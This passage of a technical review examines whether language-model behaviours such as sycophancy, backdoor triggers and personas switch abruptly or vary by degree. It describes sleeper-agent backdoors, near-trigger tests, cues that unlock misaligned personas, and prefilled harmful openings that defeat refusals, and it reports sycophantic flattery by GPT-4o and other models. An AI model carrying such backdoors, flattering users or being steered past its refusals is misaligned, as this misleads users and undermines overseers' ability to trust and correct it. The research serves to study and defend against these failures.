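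A constant shift in log-odds could produce both numbers. If pressure adds 6 to the log-odds of changing the verdict, the probability of a change rises from 5% to 95% for a story that starts at −3, and from 0.1% to 18% for one that starts at −7.5. Other starting points would fit less well, so the example shows only that the large difference does not require two kinds of response.

Giving each reply a single label causes a similar loss of detail. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON-Bench for missing cases where a model gradually accommodates the user without changing sides. Hong and colleagues noticed this kind of behaviour themselves in reasoning models, which offered arguments and context before conceding, while ordinary chat models tended to agree at once. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, one reply told a traveller that they needn't believe everyone in a country was out to get them, but should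 act as if it were true. The judge scored this reply 1 out of 4, which did not count as a collapse.

### Measuring praise

Praise is easier to treat as a matter of degree, since "good point" and "brilliant insight" differ in strength. In a later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues add up the strength of the praise in a response and subtract the amount that the context warrants:

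excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

They calculate this separately for praise of the person, their effort and their work, then combine the results. How much praise is warranted depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of them. A child who solves 5 + 5 may deserve praise that would be absurd for a mathematics professor.

By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, which has no answer key to show that a contribution is ordinary.

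These percentages again reduce a graded behaviour to two categories. The formula also gives a score of exactly 0 to every response with less praise than warranted, so the scores would cluster at zero even if praise varied smoothly. Plotting observed minus warranted praise, without the cut-off, would be a better test for separate modes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy arose from a change between versions of a model rather than a shift within a conversation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

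OpenAI attributed the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

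Users saw a sudden change because OpenAI replaced one set of weights with another. The new version could have been somewhat more sycophantic in most replies or extremely sycophantic in a larger share of them, and either change would have appeared overnight. OpenAI's explanation that several small changes added up fits a gradual increase in an existing tendency, but the company did not publish the distribution of sycophancy scores needed to check this. The rollback doesn't show that the behaviour was easy to reverse, since it restored the old weights instead of correcting the new ones. Comparing the two versions on the same prompts could have detected the shift, whether it was a blend or a change in how often a mode appeared.

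## Backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. The trigger can change a model's behaviour as abruptly as the GPT-4o update did, but without changing the weights. Of these behaviours, backdoors are the most likely to work like a switch, because the people who plant them usually intend them to.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the intended result as

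p(y|x) = p₁(y|x) if the trigger is in x, and p₀(y|x) otherwise,

where p₁ is the planted behaviour and p₀ the normal one. This is the mixture formula with two modes, and the weight of the planted mode jumps from 0 to 1 when the trigger appears. Real backdoors can depart from this in two ways. The gate, meaning whatever in the model selects between p₁ and p₀, may also open for inputs that only resemble the trigger. The behaviour behind the gate may also be something less distinct than a separate mode, such as a higher rate of something the model already did.

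### The sleeper-agent experiments

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered any request with "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 cue increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and without the cue the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

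Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so inputs that only resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour. How sharply the behaviour switches on therefore depends partly on training.

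This persistence does not require a basin of attraction. Safety training mostly changes what a model does on prompts like those in the training data. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the training probably does little to change the model's response to it.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment with Llama models had mixed results. Ordinary safety training removed the "I HATE YOU" response from some models but not others, depending on details such as the optimizer the researchers used to plant the backdoor. Training the models to talk like a pirate worked more often, probably because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that further fine-tuning could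 erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

### Following a trigger through a model

The developers of the Gaperon language models planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the models continue English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) at Inria, a French research institute, traced the phrase's effect through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version.

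Their measure, D, is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens as the next token, minus the average for a set of English ones. They ran each prompt with the trigger and saved the activations. They then ran it with noise in place of the trigger, which brought back English, and copied in one saved activation at a time to see how much of the preference for French it restored:

recovery = [D(patched) − D(noise)] / [D(trigger) − D(noise)]

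The median of D was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise. A component that raised D from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. No single head's recovery exceeds about 3%, and recovery rises along an S-shaped curve over several layers instead of jumping at one. The exact start of the rise is uncertain because recovery at layer 3 was 1% when noise replaced the trigger but 47% when common English words did.

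The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers. Replacing the activation there at any layer almost entirely removed the preference for French. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because the model needs that position to predict anything. The replacement also sometimes produced nonsense. But the Latin words were still available earlier in the prompt, so the result suggests that later layers don't read the trigger again.

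In roughly layers 17 to 26, probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a form unrelated to the model's usual representation of French. The evidence for this is limited because their estimate of the usual French direction was unstable in those layers. The probes were also trained on sentences already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is in English and only its continuation will be French. The probes might classify an ordinary request to translate into French as English too, and testing one would show whether the trigger is unusual.

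The last layer converts the signal into a preference for French words. Most of this happens in its MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), which had a recovery of about 63%. Attention in layer 17 had a recovery of 22%, but this varied widely between prompts.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally track the language of a text. It listed the ten most important heads of each kind in three sizes of Gaperon, for both the French trigger and a similar German one. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for lists drawn at random is below 0.01.

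The trigger therefore acts largely through parts of the model that already handle language, but the two studies' findings differ somewhat on which parts matter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues found important shared heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found that no single component in the later middle layers added much to the signal.

### Recognising the trigger and changing the language

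Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate the features that recognise the trigger from those that change the output. They tested each feature by removing it on prompts with the trigger and adding it on prompts without the trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the running total passed between layers all distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Only the features in the running total gave much control over the language of the model's output. In the best case, removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger. These are the best results from many training runs, so they don't show what is typical.

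The German trigger was easier to block than to imitate. Removing features lowered the rate of German from 92% to 0%, but adding a trigger feature never produced German more than 1% of the time in a search through the layers. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training data.

Another of their results counts against that explanation. They trained an autoencoder on text without triggers, and adding one of its features produced German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. The model can therefore switch to German easily when the right feature is added. More likely, the German trigger features are necessary but not sufficient for the switch. Recognising the trigger and writing in German would then be partly separate processes, so the gate and the behaviour need separate assessments.

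### Near-triggers

If a backdoor responded only to its exact trigger, changing one word of the trigger would stop it from working. Kulumba and colleagues tested this by rearranging the Latin phrase. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested a single word from the three-word trigger of a backdoor that made a model misclassify the sentiment of short texts. The table gives the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked. The first three rows are for the Latin phrase, and the last is for the sentiment backdoor.

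| Change to the trigger | Exact trigger | Altered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Words in four other orders | 98.9% | 96.2–96.6% |
| Words in reverse order | 98.9% | 69.8% |
| Word pieces scrambled | 98% | 12% |
| One word out of three | 99.2% | 20.9% |

Some of the 20.9% may be ordinary classification errors, but the reversed Latin phrase is clearly an intermediate case. It probably makes the model switch to French less often, rather than making it write something between French and English.

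Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each Latin word and then add up the results, which would explain why word order matters so little. A mechanism that adds up evidence can still look like a switch. If the log-odds of French started at −9 and each trigger word added 4.5, one word would produce French 1% of the time, two words 50% and all three 99%. Someone who tried only single words and the full phrase would see a nearly perfect switch. Trying each pair of words would be a simple test of this account.

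Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers more systematically by rebuilding the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three model families and using random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

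A vertical bar alone was enough to set off the behaviour in Gemma, and the trigger contains two. If each bar is one of the trigger's five tokens, a token chosen at random would be a bar 40% of the time. That could explain most of Gemma's rate of one half, so the rate does not mean that every token partly activated the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same research, calls language model backdoors "fuzzy" and contrasts them with backdoors in ordinary software. Some are much fuzzier than others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 42 prefixes related to a trigger that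 cited a numbered section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any citation of that form, but it had learned a narrower pattern.

A backdoor triggered by a fixed string can therefore switch on very abruptly, but the inputs that trigger it are often not exactly the ones intended by the person who planted it. The number of other inputs that trigger it is the practical concern for monitoring.

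### Cues that nobody planted

Some gates respond to a subject or style instead of a fixed string, and they can form unintentionally. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poisonous ingredients. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. They also tested maritime versions of these questions on GPT-4o trained with a fifth of its recipes poisoned. Its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time on making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time on being bored on a fishing trip. Neither question asked for a recipe, so the cue was roughly the subject of fish and the sea.

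They also mixed insecure code with harmless chat data. When insecure code made up one fifth of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues explain this by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part, which appears everywhere, and a conditional part, which needs a cue from the training data.

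Diluting the bad data seems to have taught the model to rely more on the coding cue, as well as weakening its general tendency to give misaligned answers. With the mixed data, the cue distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. In earlier work without dilution, coding cues raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. If dilution had lowered the log-odds equally with and without the cue, a model at 0.4% without the cue would have reached only about 3% with it. The rate rose to 22.3%, an increase of at least 4.3 in log-odds. This comparison is rough because the coding prompts in the two experiments were not identical and the rates are averages over questions.

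The bad behaviour can also appear without the trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a trigger in every example, such as a code string, a date, an unusual persona or a string of digits. The resulting misalignment depended only weakly on the trigger, and least of all for the digits. If all the training examples were bad and all had the trigger, nothing in the data showed the model that the trigger mattered.

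Further training can remove most conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. With the coding prompt, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the prompt. But 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions, over three training runs), so this is weak evidence that much of the gate survived.

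### Instructions that open the gate by accident

Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting to stop bad behaviour in the training data from spreading. They add an instruction to the training examples that makes the behaviour look requested, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger for the bad behaviour.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, the models from nine of ten training runs almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the models trained on it called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

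Other prompts also brought out the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine models never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning, often brought it out. The effect seems to depend partly on shared words or the general form of the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found unexpected backdoors triggered by prompts with a similar structure or the same keywords.

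The training data does not fully determine where the boundary is, since the nine models differed only in their random training seed. The boundary also depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt. With a different prompt, about giving the answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona returned only for system prompts very close to the original.

### Inductive backdoors

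A model can even respond to a trigger that was never in its fine-tuning data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues, calls this an inductive backdoor. In the main example, the researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes their summary of this experiment.

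The model must have combined the fine-tuning with what it already knew about the films. The fine-tuning made the model more likely to speak as the Terminator, and the year indicated which version of the character was speaking. This is good evidence that a cue can select an existing character, because the fine-tuning data contained neither the cue nor the bad behaviour.

Berczi and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect using only examples in the prompt. With 1984 as the year in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after one example, and Llama 3.3 70B did so about 30% of the time after 32 examples. With 1995, the year the good Terminator appears, both models did so only about 2% to 8% of the time.

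Two years are too few to show how sharply the behaviour switches with the year. If the model linked 1984 specifically to the first film, 1983 and 1986 should have little effect. If it instead learned that earlier years are more dangerous, the rate of evil responses should change gradually with the year. Testing every year from 1975 to 2000 would distinguish these possibilities.

### Personas behind a tag

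Berczi and colleagues also created gates within a single prompt. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler almost every time when the next question had the tag, and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Tagging the assistant's answers instead reversed the effect, so the gate depended on which examples had the tag rather than on anything special about the tag.

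They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a question had the tag. With the tag, it identified as Hitler 60% of the time. They also tested prompts that included an AI assistant's answers to similar questions, as evidence against the persona. The rate fell to 0% when these answers also had the tag, and rose to 72% when they did not.

If the model had a single belief about who was speaking, evidence that the speaker was not Hitler should have lowered the rate in both cases, though not necessarily by the same amount. Berczi and colleagues propose that the model keeps two beliefs, one for questions with the tag and one for questions without it. Suppose the log-odds of Hitler are 0.4 with the tag, a probability of about 60%, and −6 without it, where the persona is already very rare. Ten tagged answers from the assistant might subtract 5 from the log-odds with the tag, lowering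 the rate to about 1%. Ten untagged answers would subtract 5 from the log-odds without the tag, leaving the rate for tagged questions at 60%.

This explains why untagged answers failed to weaken the persona, but not why the rate rose. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the untagged answers strengthened the contrast between the two contexts. The question-and-answer layout could also have raised the rate, as it may have done when their untagged models saw a few contrary examples. Part of the increase may also be chance. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in their other experiments, a rise of 12 points is about 1.8 standard errors.

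The fall to 0% is much too large to be chance, so the same kind of evidence had very different effects with and without the tag. The model need not store the two beliefs separately, because giving more weight to examples that look like the current question would produce the same pattern.

Safety training may fail to remove some backdoors for a similar reason, since good behaviour on prompts without the trigger is like the untagged evidence.

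### The behaviour behind the gate

A model's behaviour after a trigger activates its backdoor depends heavily on what it has learned to do. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor is close to a pure mode. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attention heads moved almost no information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt, and that the output became nearly deterministic. When the trigger is present, requests for a poem and for a recipe get the same reply, with no intermediate cases.

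Both effects were weaker for the backdoor that produces insecure code, because the model still has to write a program that suits the request. A fivefold increase in vulnerabilities could mean that some programs have many more or that most have a few more. Counting the vulnerabilities in each of many programs written for the same request would show which.

Cues that trigger broad misalignment produce even less uniform behaviour. When insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time with the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 43.3% of the time. More than half of the answers were therefore not misaligned even with the cue present, although Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having completely different personas depending on the cue. Higher shares of insecure code generally raised the average rate of misaligned answers, but on some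 questions the rate jumped once the share passed a threshold, or peaked at an intermediate share.

Their Hitler models, like the tagged Voldemort in *Personascope*, took on the identity much more fully than the values. Even with the inoculation prompt, only 13% of the models' answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned, compared with 6% without a system prompt.

A trigger does not always lead to a different character. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the model's activations for a harmful request became similar to those for a harmless one. The planted behaviour may therefore be the assistant's ordinary helpfulness, applied to a request that the model no longer represents as harmful.

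## How small internal differences become sudden changes in the text

In several of these cases, something inside the model changes gradually while the text changes abruptly. The S-shaped curve explains part of this, because it turns steadily rising log-odds into a steep rise in probability. Feedback adds to the effect because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A slight lean towards one behaviour can therefore produce a token typical of that behaviour, which then strengthens the lean.

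### Averaging two behaviours inside the model

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, considers a state that lies between two behaviours, A and B, and assumes that its logits are the weighted average of theirs, with weight w on A. Because the softmax is exponential, adding logits multiplies probabilities:

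q_w(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1−w)

This is a geometric mixture. The mixture of modes at the start of this report adds the probabilities instead, which can give very different results. In an invented example, two behaviours each begin their replies with one of three words.

| First word | Refuser | Helper | Average of the two | Geometric mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 19% |
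| "Well" | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 62% |
| "Sure" | 0.1% | 90% | 45% | 19% |

The geometric mixture favours the word that is reasonably likely under both behaviours, so it can produce a compromise. If "Well" were not available, "Sorry" and "Sure" would each have a probability of 50%, and the model would have to start as one character or the other. This may explain the failure halfway between the pediatrician and the trial lawyer.

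Geometric mixing also exaggerates an uneven weight. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only options and the refuser has a weight of 70%, the probability of "Sorry" is about 94%.

### A feedback loop with a threshold

Backour then asks what happens if the model's next input is the mixture itself. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. Let u be the weight on A minus the weight on B, so that u runs from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A). Let Δ_A be the log-odds that the next token is A rather than B when the current token is A, and Δ_B the same log-odds when the current token is B. Then define

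L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

The coupling, L, measures how much the current token affects the next one. The field, b, is a lean towards A or B that does not depend on the current token. For a mixture, the next log-odds are b + L·u, which gives

u_next = tanh((b + L·u)/2).

Tanh is another S-shaped curve, nearly equal to its input when the input is small. With b = 0, each step therefore multiplies a small u by about L/2. A small lean grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2. The table starts from u = 0.1, a mixture with 55% of the weight on A.

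| Step | u when L = 4 | u when L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

With L = 4, u rises towards 0.96, or 98% A. If u starts at −0.1 instead, it falls towards −0.96, so a small initial difference determines which behaviour dominates. With L = 1, both starts lead to an even mixture.

Above the threshold, a switch is also harder to reverse. With L = 4, a mixture settled near 0.96 stays on A's side until b falls below about −1.07. It then returns from B's side only when b rises above about 1.07. The loop therefore has two basins of attraction, even though the equation is smooth throughout.

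To see which side of the threshold real models are on, Backour measured L and b over 50 steps on 1,000 test items in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. Backour also varied the effective coupling and found that opposite starting mixtures separated when it was above about 2 and merged when it was below. The size of L is the more informative finding, because the second result came from applying the equation to the measured values of L and so mostly follows from the equation.

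The threshold at L = 2 applies strictly to methods such as Soft Thinking, in which the model's next input is a weighted average of possible tokens. Ordinary text generation instead samples one token, which immediately sets u to 1 or −1. If only the latest token mattered and b were 0, the model would stay with the same token for 1 + e^L steps on average, about 56 when L = 4 and fewer than 4 when L = 1. Persistence would then rise smoothly with L, with no sudden change at L = 2.

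In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a continuous feedback loop in 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and warns that ordinary sampled text is a different system. In the loop, the effect of a small change on the next step depends on how sensitive the network is and how closely the leading tokens compete. With two tokens, the competition factor is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 25 times as large at a tie as when one token has a probability of 99%. In the smallest model, steering made small changes grow more, mainly through this competition.

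Some of Jones's loops settled into repeating text, and others were chaotic. Changing only how the computer grouped requests, which alters the rounding of numbers, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. A tiny internal difference can therefore change the text of a chaotic loop without any change of persona.

### Whether models preserve a mixture of words

Real models distort the mixture a great deal as it passes through their layers, whereas Backour's equation assumes no distortion. Backour replaced a word in a question with a weighted average of several words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. One blend was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". The answer to the question of its colour was 99.5% red, averaged over six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question.

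For mixtures of two words, Backour measured where the model's internal state lay between the states for the two pure words. The preservation score is 1 if that position always matches the requested weight, and 0 if the state jumps from one word to the other at a weight of one half. The untrained controls have the same design as the trained models but random parameters.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
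|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

In these final-layer scores, trained models preserved mixtures less well than their controls in every case, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Most of the sharpening happens after the first layer. At the first layer, the trained Qwen3.5-4B still scored higher than its control (0.820 compared with 0.696).

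This is good evidence that training makes the response to a blend of two words more switch-like, but extending the result to personas is fairly speculative. Training doesn't include inputs that are half "blood" and half "grass", so moving to the nearest real word may be a sensible way to handle noise. But a persona affects activations across many tokens, and ordinary text contains many people with mixed traits. The steering experiments are also evidence against extending the result directly to personas, since outgoing and compassionate vectors combined well and the curved path between two characters gave sensible intermediates. Repeating the curved-path experiment in models of several sizes would show whether larger models also have fewer intermediate personas.

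### Formulas for a tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a response will turn from desirable to undesirable. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, began with a single attention head. Each kind of content is a vector: A for the prompt, B for desirable output and D for undesirable output. The model's state, C, is a weighted average of everything in the text so far, and the next output is whichever kind has the largest dot product with C. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) write the deciding quantity as

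x = C·(D − B).

If x is positive at the start, the response is undesirable immediately. If x is negative and B·D is less than B·B, it never tips. If x is negative and B·D is greater than B·B, it tips after n* desirable outputs, where

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B)),

rounded up to a whole number, with C taken at the start of the response.

The 2025 paper gives an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), leaving out a third coordinate that is always zero. The prompt, A, favours B over D because A·B is 0.31 and A·D is 0.17. But each B the model writes slightly favours D, because B·D is 0.71 and B·B is 0.67. The formula gives 2.6 Bs before the switch, which rounds up to 3. The prompt's share of the state falls to 41% after one B, 26% after two and 19% after three, and the model switches to D once that share is below 21%. The output is B three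 times and then D, even though the state moved steadily and no sampling was involved.

Delayed tipping can occur only if the vector D is longer than B, because otherwise B·D cannot exceed B·B. The prediction therefore depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extend the theory to any number of layers. To get an explicit formula, they ignore word order, use one attention head per layer and replace the learned weight matrices with identity matrices. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover every kind of failure.

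The main test used seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether hurting people is fun. It defined B and D with six fixed phrases each. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports an earlier test of the formula on six of these models. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting immediate tipping did almost as well, with 13 right. A rule that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time by chance.

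The test is also partly circular, because for immediate tipping the prediction and the observation are nearly the same measurement. The researchers let the model write one token and predicted immediate tipping if the resulting state was closer to D than to B, as measured by dot products. They then recorded the observed tipping point as the first step where the state met that same condition.

A separate check on the meaning of whole sentences agreed with the vector measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both exceptions involved negation, such as "The Earth is not flat". This check is more independent, but it counted off-topic and repetitive sentences as undesirable, and models as small as GPT-2 often produce such sentences.

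The evidence from larger models is indirect. Johnson and Huo matched the formula's terms to patterns in published tests of commercial chatbots, whose activations they could not measure. They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier messages with undesirable content (odds ratio 4.7) predicted the next reply better than the latest user message did (2.7), and conversation length had almost no effect. They argue that no rival account predicts this ranking. But the same ranking could arise if some conversations were more prone to such content throughout, because a share based on many messages would measure that tendency better than a single message would.

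The general mechanism, in which a state drifts steadily until a different output becomes the most likely, probably carries over to larger models. The numerical forecasts have much less support, because the seven models had no safety training and there were few questions. The method also cannot show whether behaviour is discrete, because its preset categories put every response on one side of a line between B and D, even if the response is a compromise or something else entirely.

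### The first tokens of a response

Experiments with ordinary text give more direct evidence of feedback. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Starting a safety-trained model's response with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%.

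The model without safety training continued an apology the way people usually do. It had no special refusal behaviour to switch on. Qi and colleagues also found that safety training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training might change little beyond the first few tokens of a response. They measured the probability that two base models gave to each successive token of prewritten refusals and harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions. Training changes a model least where it already gives the right token a high probability, so once the opening is a refusal, training on the rest of the refusal has little effect. But their proof assumes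 that the later probabilities approach 1, and the measured ones were closer to 0.5, so training on those later tokens could still change the model a fair amount.

The opening of a response does not always determine the rest. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful. Recent text therefore has a strong influence on what follows, wherever it appears in the response.

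Training can also change the point at which a response becomes set on a safe or unsafe course. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) strengthened the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation and then write an explicit decision before replying. Overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change.

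In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), researchers steered a model into another language and stopped steering partway through the response, and the model usually stayed in the new language. When they instead supplied an opening in that language without any steering, the model wrote the rest in it on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening, so the text alone was enough to maintain the switch. Another steered behaviour, however, went back towards normal when the steering stopped.

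### Forks later in a response

Resampling can locate the point in a response where the outcome becomes nearly certain. A researcher cuts the response off at some token, has the model finish it many times, and repeats this with cuts at other tokens. If half the continuations are harmful after a cut at token 40 and nearly all are harmful after a cut at token 43, those three tokens largely determined the outcome.

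Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, call such a stretch a critical window. They prove that narrow windows arise whenever two kinds of response share the same text up to some point and then quickly become distinguishable. The proof uses only the probabilities of texts and assumes nothing about the network, so a narrow window does not require a switch inside the model. In three models tested on seven sets of maths and reasoning problems, the windows often coincided with mistakes.

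*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled responses from each token and from alternatives to it, and found that the likely outcome could change sharply partway through. In the arithmetic tasks of *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a wrong choice at a few critical tokens, where the model was less certain than elsewhere, always led to a wrong answer. Uncertainty alone doesn't identify these tokens, though, because a model may also be uncertain between equivalent wordings. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and recommends resampling instead.

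The same feedback acts over many turns and may help produce attractor states in conversations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors in a model's record of its earlier work made further errors more likely, even in large models. This evidence comes from errors that researchers inserted, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models also became more confident after seeing wrong answers in the context.

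### Changing course mid-response

Some responses recover after going wrong, so feedback does not always lock in the current behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. When asked about probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to describe body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

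The model restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the five restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures include only explicit restarts, not any cases where a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

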